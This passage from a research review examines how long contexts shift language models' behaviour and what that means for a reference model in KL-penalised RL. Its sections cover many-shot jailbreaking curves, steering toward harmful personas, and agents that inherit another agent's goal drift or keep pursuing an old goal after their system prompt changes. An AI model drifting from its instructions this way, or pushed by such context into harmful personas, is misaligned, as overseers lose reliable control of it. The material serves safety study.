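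In a hypothetical case with $C=4$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$, the loss is 2 nats after 4 shots, 0.5 after 64 and 0.25 after 256, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.14, 0.61 and 0.78. Every fourfold increase in the number of shots halves the loss. The curve has no threshold, and if the law held, a researcher who measured the loss at 4 and 16 shots could extrapolate with some confidence.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that the same pattern holds for behaviour that training had suppressed, up to hundreds of examples.

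The power law fails at zero shots, where it gives an infinite loss and a probability of zero. A short-prompt audit is done at zero shots, so its result cannot be the starting point of a power-law curve. Arora and colleagues therefore also tested two formulas that stay finite there. One is a bounded power law, $C(1+n/n_c)^{-\alpha}+K$, in which the loss stays nearly constant until the number of shots, $n$, approaches $n_c$. The other is a logistic curve in the logarithm of $n$.

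### The Bayesian law

Their main alternative comes from the mixture of authors itself. They treat each shot as a single symbol and assume that all the shots are equally informative. Let $\rho_m$ be the prior probability of author $m$ and $P_m$ the probability that this author would produce an example of the demonstrated kind. Bayes' rule makes the weight on author $m$ after $n$ shots proportional to $\rho_m P_m^{\,n}$. Averaging the authors' predictions with these weights gives the probability of the next example:

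$$p_n=\frac{\sum_m \rho_m\,P_m^{\,\kappa n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m\,P_m^{\,\kappa n}}$$

The extra parameter $\kappa$ measures how many ideal updates one shot is worth, since real examples contain many tokens and differ in how much they reveal. Arora and colleagues write it as $K$ and call it efficiency.

With every possible author included, the law has too many parameters to fit reliably. The practical version groups them into the author being demonstrated, marked $+$, and everyone else, marked $-$:

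$$p_n=\frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,\kappa n+1}+\rho_-P_-^{\,\kappa n+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,\kappa n}+\rho_-P_-^{\,\kappa n}}$$

The shape of this curve is easier to see after rewriting it as an average of two predictions:

$$p_n=w_nP_++(1-w_n)P_-,\qquad \log\frac{w_n}{1-w_n}=\log\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}+\kappa n\log\frac{P_+}{P_-}$$

Here $w_n$ is the posterior probability of the demonstrated author. Its log odds rise by the same amount with every shot, so $p_n$ follows an S-shaped curve, as in the earlier two-author example. The curve is almost flat at first, then steep, then level at $P_+$.

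The table compares the power law above with an invented mixture in which $\rho_+=0.001$, $P_+=0.9$, $P_-=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.1$.

| Shots | Power law | Two-author mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 256 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

After 16 shots, the mixture's prediction is less than three percentage points above its starting value, but by 32 shots it has passed 50%. Measurements that stopped at 16 shots would capture most of the power law's early rise but almost none of the mixture's.

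A mixture can still produce something close to a power law, for example when the authors form a continuum. Suppose they differ only in how often they state falsehoods, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance. After $n$ falsehoods in a row, the exact Bayesian probability of another is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The loss is $\log\frac{n+2}{n+1}$, which for large $n$ is close to $1/n$, a power law with $C=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $K=0$. In this case the model shifts gradually toward less honest authors, without switching suddenly from one to another.

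Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. If four behaviours switch at 10, 40, 160 and 640 shots, their average rises slowly across the whole range. Published curves are usually averages over many prompts, so a smooth curve does not rule out a sudden change within a particular trajectory.

### Which law predicts longer contexts

To compare the laws, Arora and colleagues trained small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on text from five hidden Markov models, the kind of synthetic source Xie and colleagues had used. Each test text was a series of short segments from a single source, and the researchers recorded the probability the network gave to the correct last token of each segment. Networks with one or two layers did not learn from the examples, so the comparison covers those with 3 to 16 layers.

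The power law and the Bayesian law fit the complete curves almost equally well, with average errors of 0.027 and 0.028 as a fraction of the mean probability. The differences were larger when the laws were fitted to the first 5% of the points and used to predict the rest. The Bayesian law then had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law.

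This advantage was fragile. When fitted to only the first 10% of the points, the power law predicted the rest better than the Bayesian law in the networks with 8, 12 and 16 layers. The result also depended on how the researchers cut the number of parameters. Grouping the authors differently raised the Bayesian error to 0.060, and the full version, with no grouping, had an error of 0.182, the worst of any formula. The task also favoured the Bayesian law, because the training text really did come from a mixture of five sources.

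These results support trying several formulas rather than one when an audit fits curves at short context lengths to predict behaviour at long ones. The choice of formula matters most for rare behaviours, where the power law predicts a visible early rise and the two-author mixture predicts almost none. Neither formula covers the far end of the context window. In their tests of seven instruction-tuned models, Arora and colleagues discarded the last 10% of each window because many models degraded there.

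### What fine-tuning changes

Developers often use a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, so it matters which part of the curve fine-tuning affects. Lowering the prior $\rho_+$ moves the curve to the right, so the behaviour takes more examples to appear but reaches the same level. Lowering $P_+$ reduces that level. Lowering $\kappa$ makes each example count for less, so the change is later and more gradual.

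In the earlier comparison of the base and tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues attribute the effect of tuning to a lower prior, because the fitted posterior still rose close to its maximum. The other parameters also changed, but in no consistent direction. The table gives them for three personality quizzes and a benchmark of requests that a safety-tuned model should refuse. For the quizzes, the researchers fitted $P_+$ separately for the trait and its opposite.

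| Behaviour | $\kappa$, base | $\kappa$, tuned | $P_+$, base | $P_+$, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

The tuned model had a lower efficiency but a much higher ceiling on the quizzes, and a higher efficiency but a lower ceiling on the harmful requests. Efficiency alone doesn't determine which model changed faster, since the evidence per shot is $\kappa\log(P_+/P_-)$. Even so, a drop in $P_+$ from 0.85 to 0.39 is hard to describe as a change in the prior alone. The Bayesian law also fitted the harmful-request benchmark poorly. Its error for the tuned model was 0.19, compared with about 0.02 on the quizzes, so the parameters in the last row are the least reliable.

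The base model's quiz results don't imply that a base model used as a reference would resist a dishonest author in ordinary prose. Its fitted ceiling for harmful traits was only about 0.6, where choosing between "yes" and "no" at random would give 0.5, but the ceiling was about as low for the opposite, harmless traits. The base model seems to have been poor at answering such quizzes consistently in any character.

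Arora and colleagues fine-tuned each synthetic network on text from only one of the five sources, using between 1% and 100% as much data as in five passes through the pretraining set. A little fine-tuning strongly changed the fitted prior but left what the networks had learned about the other four sources mostly intact, as in their account of Llama. More fine-tuning also lowered $P_+$ for those four sources, so examples in the context no longer fully restored the networks' behaviour on them. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted or the examples lost their effect.

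Arora and colleagues then tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. DPO reduced $P_+$ for every source, including the preferred one, and all the formulas fitted worse as training went on. The claim that fine-tuning changes only the prior therefore describes light tuning, not fine-tuning in general. They suggest that instruction tuning may count as light because developers spend so little computation on it compared with pretraining.

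### Changing the prior and the evidence separately

Comparing two versions of a model changes many things at once. Bigelow and colleagues instead varied the prior within a single model by adding the vectors described earlier, a technique called activation steering, while the examples supplied the evidence. With $m$ for the strength of the steering and $N$ for the number of shots, the log odds of the demonstrated persona are

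$$\log\frac{p(\text{persona})}{p(\text{other})}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ is the prior log odds without steering, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence.

The last term connects the two laws. If the loss on the $n$th example, above its floor, follows a power law $A\,n^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1, then the total over $N$ examples is approximately

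$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}A\,n^{-\alpha}\approx\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}$$

Bigelow and colleagues use this total as the accumulated evidence, with $\gamma=A/(1-\alpha)$. The curve is still S-shaped, but as a function of $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $N$. They chose this discount because earlier measurements had found power laws, so it describes how models behave and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

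$$N^*=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Because the exponent is greater than 1, a lower prior delays the change by more than it would if evidence grew in proportion to $N$. With $\alpha=0.5$, doubling the initial deficit in log odds quadruples the number of examples needed. The same correction applies to the careful and persuasive authors described earlier. When evidence accumulated at a constant rate, the policy needed only 46 more tokens if the persuader was ten times rarer. With $\alpha=0.3$, it would need about 650 more. Tuning that lowers the prior on dishonest authors therefore helps more than it would at a constant rate, although 650 tokens are only about 1% of a 65,000-token trajectory.

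The main experiments used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Someone with that persona would answer "yes" to half of them, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer. The researchers tested 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples. They averaged results over 100 random sequences of examples for each combination of steering strength and context length, then fitted the formula to the averages.

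| Model (instruction-tuned) | Correlation for answer probabilities | Correlation for the switching point $N^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

They also applied the formula to a task with rotated sentiment labels, like Agarwal and colleagues'. The correlation was 0.96, and the model needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas. For ordinary traits to which the model already gave a high prior, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B as well as it fitted the 8-billion-parameter model, but the larger model switched much sooner, often after only a few examples. If that pattern holds for base models, a larger reference model would follow a change of author sooner.

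Each fit included the full range of context lengths but left out some steering strengths, and these correlations are for predictions at the strengths left out. They are good evidence that steering and examples add together as the formula assumes. They don't show whether measurements at short context lengths can predict behaviour at longer ones, which Arora and colleagues tried to do with the first 5% of their points. Many of the curves also stayed close to a probability of 1 for much of their length, where a good fit is easy, though Bigelow and colleagues reweighted the data to reduce this effect.

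The additive rule for steering also holds only over a limited range. With very strong steering, answers moved toward chance even after many examples, and in at least one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The formula covers only two possibilities, the persona and everything else, and it describes the average over many contexts. It does not directly predict when the reference model would switch within a single trajectory that alternates between honest and dishonest passages.

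## Drift when the context contains no demonstrations

A many-shot prompt contains repeated demonstrations of the behaviour that the researcher then measures, but an RL trajectory rarely does. It consists of reasoning, dialogue, commands and tool output, and a false claim may appear only once, in the middle of other text. If only demonstrations shifted behaviour, the curves in the previous section would matter much less for a reference model.

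Most tests of context without demonstrations use assistant models, so their results apply more directly to a supervised fine-tuned reference model than to a base model.

### Talking and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked assistants a question, had them do another task in the same context, and then repeated the question.

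In the talking conditions, two assistants from different model families discussed 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas for up to ten rounds. The researchers chose safety queries that one model accepted and another refused. In a debate, each assistant took a side and tried to convince the other. In the persuasion condition, only one assistant tried to convince the other, using an assigned technique such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy.

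In the reading condition, the assistant read political texts of up to 80,000 words, half of them conservative and half progressive, and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. In a research condition, it searched the web for material on the same topics and wrote a report.

The researchers also tested behaviour, because a model may state a new opinion without acting on it. They gave the assistant a task and several tools. Each choice implied a position, and another model judged which position the choice reflected. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of behaviours that changed. The persuasion column shows results for persuasion with facts.

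| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
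| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

The large figures for debate and persuasion come from questions on which models often disagree, so they probably overstate how easily an ordinary answer would change. Not every change is for the worse, either. Claude often refused the safety queries, and when it did, it tended to persuade the other assistant that the request was harmful.

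The reading condition is closer to what happens to a reference model, since nobody was arguing with the assistant. Stated beliefs generally moved toward the politics of the text. The behaviour figures are harder to interpret because the research condition left mostly short excerpts and summaries in the context, yet changed tool choices about as often as reading did. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which a control with neutral text of the same length would have measured.

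Geng and colleagues also tested whether particular sentences caused the shift. For each survey question, they masked the 10 to 200 sentences in the text closest to it in meaning. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text and 83% to 90% after reading the masked versions. DeepSeek V3.1's results moved in both directions, and each percentage rests on only about 30 answers. The researchers conclude that the framing of the whole text causes the shift more than the relevant facts do. This is what we would expect if the model were inferring an author, because a book on one political subject is evidence about its author's views on others. However, the masking may have left relevant sentences in place, since a similarity score can miss some of them and a long book has thousands of sentences.

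### Taking over another agent's history

A reference model scores a trajectory that another model began. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in a similar position in *Inherited Goal Drift*. The agents managed a simulated stock portfolio under a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to maximize profit and ignore carbon emissions, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to do the opposite. When all the money is invested, the drift score is the share held in stocks that serve the opposing goal, so 0 means full adherence and 1 means complete drift.

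GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, drifted under this pressure. The other models stayed at zero for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. These were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning.

Menon and colleagues then had each newer model continue the same 30-step run, in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten more steps with the system prompt unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

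Fewer models consistently recovered after a longer history. In another version, the agent had to minimize emissions for a set number of steps and then switch to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the emissions phase and ten further steps before a newer model took over. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently reached zero drift within ten steps when the emissions phase had lasted 16 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did when it had lasted 32.

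Some models also kept pursuing a goal from their own history. The researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck with profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did too.

A short test would not have predicted which models drifted. When the system prompt and the next user message simply contradicted each other, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, although it was among the models that drifted most when given GPT-4o-mini's history. The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over a run under pressure. The samples are small, mostly ten runs per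 condition for stock trading and five for the emergency room.

These histories may still contain demonstrations. Nobody wrote them as examples, but each step shows an agent in the same situation making the kind of decision that the next step requires. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) ran the original version of the stock-trading test with the context filled with an agent's meaningless replies to user messages. Drift increased with the number of replies, which they took as evidence that agents match patterns in the context. Hundreds of similar tool calls in an RL trajectory could act as demonstrations in the same way.

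### Length or content

A long context might change behaviour simply by being long. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Li and colleagues as finding that models drift from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instructions receive less attention as the rest of the context grows. Separating the effect of length from that of content requires comparing long contexts with different contents.

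In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison using 57 long sessions of people doing real work with coding agents. They copied the context at several points and added a short unrelated question to each copy, such as which programming language the model likes best. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and turns. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner, in which the model disclaims personal preferences.

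In tests on one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 assistant models scored on average at least 0.3 points lower than they did after the filler. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, but text without content did not. The shift therefore came from reading real agent work of almost any kind. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also found that content matters. During long conversations, the internal activations of three assistant models consistently moved away from the usual assistant persona when the subject was therapy or the philosophy of AI.

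The size of the shift is much less certain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores for Claude Sonnet 5 fell by an average of 0.165 points, but five judge models disagreed even about the direction of the shift. Measures that need no judge, such as reply length and hedging, support a change in manner. On simple factual control questions, Ding and colleagues found almost no change in nearly all models. This is mildly reassuring for honesty, but the coding sessions were not full of false claims, so they contained little evidence of a dishonest author.

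Nearly all models returned to their usual manner when given a 78-token exchange that reminded them they were AI assistants and showed them how to format a reply. If the session had built up overwhelming evidence for a different author, such a short reminder should not have been enough, unless the models treat a late instruction as the start of a new situation. A reference model scoring a policy's trajectory doesn't get this reminder.

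### Growing or bounded drift

The most explicit case against steadily growing drift comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*. They compared small assistant models with GPT-4.1, which served as a fixed standard of good behaviour. At each turn $t$, both models read the same conversation history $x_{<t}$, and the researchers computed

$$D_t=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

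where $q$ is the tested model and $p$ is GPT-4.1. One task was to rewrite a passage under fixed constraints for eight turns while a user made increasingly incompatible requests. In the other, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated around a roughly constant level, and reminders of the goal usually lowered it.

To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

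$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t+\text{noise}$$

The change is zero on average at $D^*=-a/b$, which they call the equilibrium. They interpret a negative $b$ as a force that pulls the divergence back. For Llama-3.1-8B on the rewriting task, $a=29.2$ and $b=-1.43$, so $D^*\approx20.4$.

A negative slope $b$ is weak evidence that something pulls the divergence back toward equilibrium. If each $D_t$ were an independent draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually precede a lower one, and the slope would be about −1 without any such pull. The fitted slope for Llama-3.1-70B is −1.05. Even a rising series can have a negative slope. If the divergence rose by half a standard deviation of the noise at every turn for seven turns, $b$ would be roughly −0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope is −2.44, which makes the fitted equation unstable because every departure from equilibrium changes sign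 and grows by 44% at the next turn.

The measurements are also hard to reconcile. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself should be zero, but Dongre and colleagues give it as below 0.05 in one place, about 0.7 in another and 1.8 in a third. The simpler observation that divergence did not climb over eight to ten turns does not depend on the fitted line.

For a reference model, the bigger problem is that GPT-4.1 is conditioned on the same history as the tested model, so $D_t$ cannot detect a shift that both models share. In an invented example, the tested model makes a false statement with probability 2% at the first turn and GPT-4.1 does so with probability 1%. By the tenth turn, the history has raised these probabilities to 60% and 58%. If each statement is classified only as true or false, the divergence falls from 0.0039 to 0.0008 nats, even though both models have become far less honest. $D_t$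 has the same form as the KL penalty's per-token term, so a stable $D_t$ means that the penalty per turn is stable, but not that the reference still behaves as it did on a short prompt.

Detecting that shift requires comparing the same model under different contexts. Geng et al. and Ding et al. did this, with mixed results.

| Measurement | Range of context | Change as the context grew |
|---|---|---|
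| Geng and colleagues, stated beliefs under persuasion | 2 to 10 rounds | Early change, then roughly level |
| Geng and colleagues, behaviour under persuasion | 2 to 10 rounds | Continued to grow |
| Geng and colleagues, beliefs after conservative texts | 5,000 to 80,000 tokens | Generally grew |
| Geng and colleagues, beliefs after progressive texts | 5,000 to 80,000 tokens | Early change or none |
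| Menon and colleagues, takeover after a goal switch | 16 or 32 steps before the switch | More drift after the longer history for most models |
| Ding and colleagues, assistant manner | First tenth of a session to its end | Present at the first checkpoint, then slightly smaller |

The S-shaped curve of a mixture of authors can produce both patterns. If measurements begin after the steep part, the drift looks bounded, which may be what happened in the coding sessions. When Ding and colleagues measured the early part of one session more closely, some models shifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps.

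Drift that levels off can therefore still be harmful. For KL anchoring, the level matters more than whether drift is still rising, because a reference that settles at a 40% rate of falsehoods gives poor protection for the rest of the trajectory. A trajectory can also change character partway through, for example when a policy stops investigating and begins to argue for its answer. A level measured on uniform text is weak evidence about drift in such a trajectory.

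### Repetition as a rival explanation

A model may also continue dishonest text dishonestly because it copies the preceding text, without inferring a different author. The evidence for copying comes from base models such as GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters), which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues studied in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). When they searched for the model's most probable continuation of a passage, the result often repeated the same phrase endlessly. Each repetition made the next one more probable for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones.

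In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and repeated each one 100 times. More than 90% of a sentence's tokens were more probable the second time it appeared. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. They reached a high ceiling after a few repetitions for ordinary sentences but rose more slowly for random strings.

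*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that ten repetitions greatly raised a sentence's probability in every model size it tested. In one example, repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

No author in the training text wrote those random strings, so recognizing a familiar author's opinions cannot explain why they became more probable. The language model could still be recognizing a repetitive kind of document, since a source that repeats itself counts as another author in the mixture model. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that looping correlates strongly with repetition in the training data and drops when training limits attention to repeated words.

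As with retrieval, copying should have a narrower effect than a change of author. Copying alone should not make new false claims more probable. Three changes to the context would help distinguish copying from a change of author.

| Change to the context | If the model is copying | If it infers another author |
|---|---|---|
| Replace repeated claims with paraphrases | The effect shrinks | The effect mostly remains |
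| Ask about a subject the text never mentions | Little effect | The effect carries over |
| Present the same words as a quotation that the writer rejects | The effect mostly remains | The effect shrinks or reverses |

By these criteria, copying explains little of the drift in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because unrelated coding sessions contain no answers about favourite languages to copy. The masking test in Geng and colleagues' reading condition is weaker evidence against copying. Copying could explain more of the results in the takeover experiments. A model that continues to buy low-emission stocks after 30 steps of such purchases may only be repeating the most common action. Many of the models named the correct goal and spent new money accordingly but failed to sell what the earlier agent had bought, which looks more like inertia than a change of author. In published transcripts,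 Qwen3-235B also wrote under headings much like GPT-4o-mini's after taking over from it, which either copying or a change of author could explain.

### Base models

Loops are most common when a program always picks highly probable tokens. RL trajectories normally come from sampling, which breaks loops but can cause another kind of drift. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large's full distribution, the text became incoherent rather than repetitive, and it was less predictable to the model than human text. They suggest that the model samples too many unlikely tokens and then has difficulty returning to human-like text from the resulting context.

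In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had a much larger base model, Llama-3.1-70B, continue web text and tracked its *entropy*, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. They varied the sampling *temperature* $\tau$, which makes the chance of drawing a token proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. At temperature 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged, entropy stayed roughly flat along the text. At lower temperatures, which favour probable tokens, it fell as the text grew, and at a high temperature it rose. Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that the model becomes more confident after a run of unsurprising tokens.

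This fits the earlier point that an ideal mixture does not drift on average over its own samples but may drift on other text. Changing the temperature departs only mildly from the model's own distribution, and a policy trained on reward may depart much further. However, the experiment used only 20 continuations per temperature, and entropy does not measure honesty, since a model can be equally uncertain about its next word whether it is continuing a careful report or a fraudulent one.

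*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that longer outputs often had lower entropy per token in the base models tested. This correlation is across different outputs, so it could arise because repetitive texts run longer, even if no text becomes more predictable as it continues.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base and tuned models directly, though only with short contexts. Added context reduced factual performance by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5% in three base models, and by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5% in their instruction-tuned versions. In its tests on questions about values, tuning helped in some model families and hurt in others. If the factual result also holds for long trajectories, the experiments on assistants would understate how far a base model used as the reference shifts.

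## What a base model predicts after text written by a tuned model

Researchers studying what tuning changes have put base models through nearly the same calculation that a KL penalty applies to its reference model. Their results show how closely a base model's predictions match a tuned model's text, and whether the match improves as the text gets longer.

The tuned model first answers a query $x$, producing tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. For every position $t$, the researcher gives the base model the query and the answer up to that point and records its distribution over the next token. The last step is to compare this with the tuned model's distribution for the same prefix, for example by computing

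$$D_t=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

If the tuned model samples its answers as it does in training, the average of $D_t$ is the per-token term of the KL penalty.

### Agreement on most tokens

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known early measurement of how base models rank the tokens that tuned models choose. The researchers ran 1,000 queries through three tuned 7-billion-parameter models, always picking the most probable token, and checked where each model's base version ranked that token. Base Llama-2 ranked 77.7% of its chat version's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. In every pair, fewer than 8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, whether the tuned model had gone through RLHF or only supervised fine-tuning.

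The models disagreed mostly on stylistic tokens, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model already ranked the name "Chihuahua" first, along with most of the details about the dog's weight and length. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

This agreement does not guarantee a low KL divergence when the base model is the reference, because two models can rank the same token first and still give it very different probabilities. If the tuned model gives it a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.40, the KL divergence at that position is at least 0.86 nats. The 77.7% also probably overstates agreement along an RL trajectory, because greedy decoding avoids the unlikely tokens that sampling sometimes produces. Neither agreement nor the divergence that Dongre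 and colleagues measured is a test of truth, because both models may favour the same false conclusion.

Lin and colleagues also found that the average KL divergence between the models fell over the course of the answer, while the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose to nearly 1 by the end. The answers were short, averaging about 250 words for the Llama-2 chat model.

### A short prefix in an assistant's style

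If a base model's predictions differ from an assistant's mainly in the opening words, supplying the opening might be enough to make the base model behave like an assistant. Lin and colleagues tested this with a fixed 1,011-token prompt they call URIAL. It starts with a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three example queries with answers. They wrote the answers in the style of a commercial chatbot, with a warm restatement of the question, a numbered list and a closing summary. In one example, the user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

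Language models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a bare template around the query and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of its tuned chat version. Mistral-7b with URIAL scored 4.63, above the 4.44 of its own tuned version. Mistral scored almost the same with a different set of three examples, so the result does not depend on one particular set.

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) describes an even smaller intervention, made within the answer itself. A large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token drops below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A small tuned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. Uncertainty is a good guide to where a word is needed, because when a base model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the base model disagreed with its tuned counterpart more than 90% of the time.

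The 7-billion-parameter chat model supplied about 10% of the tokens. With those tokens, the base model Llama-2-70b averaged 57.9% on 11 benchmarks, up from 33.8% by itself. The small chat model scored 42.5% alone, and the fully tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 56.7%. On one arithmetic problem, the base model by itself immediately gave a wrong number. With "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's" inserted, it worked through the steps and got the right one.

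The inserted words carried almost no information about the problem, so the gain must come largely from the kind of answer they lead the base model to write. But Fei and colleagues kept inserting words throughout the answer, so their scores don't show how long the effect of the first few would have lasted.

### RL-trained reasoning models

Both of those studies used chat models. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to RL training. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL on problems with checkable answers. One was trained with SimpleRL, a recipe built on GRPO, and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets updates raise a token's probability further. The RL models sampled 32 answers to each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model and the RL model that wrote the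 answer then both scored every position.

The researchers compared the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from the average of the two distributions and cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Before comparing the distributions at each position, they removed the least likely tokens, which together held 30% of the probability, but the pattern was similar without this step.

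Even where the two models clearly differed, RL had mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. In these places, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. For DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether these few positions account for the gain in accuracy. In one test, the base model wrote the answer, but the RL model chose the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a small threshold. In the other, the models swapped roles. The table gives the average number of tokens actually changed per answer and the resulting accuracy.

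| Test and RL method | RL tokens put into base answers | Accuracy | Base tokens put into RL answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 26% to below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 45% to below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 13% to below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to below 4.5% |

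Replacing a few dozen tokens was enough to recover or erase the whole effect of SimpleRL. The base model's replacements were usually reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the original words, but the solutions still went wrong.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) confirms the result with three pairs of models and compares ways of choosing which tokens to replace. Selecting by entropy or KL divergence, the researchers had to replace up to 30% of the base model's tokens to match the RL model. About 10% was enough when they selected by the signed quantity

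$$\Delta\log p=\log\pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

and replaced the tokens that RL had made much less likely. This is the same log ratio that a KL penalty charges, with the base model as the reference.

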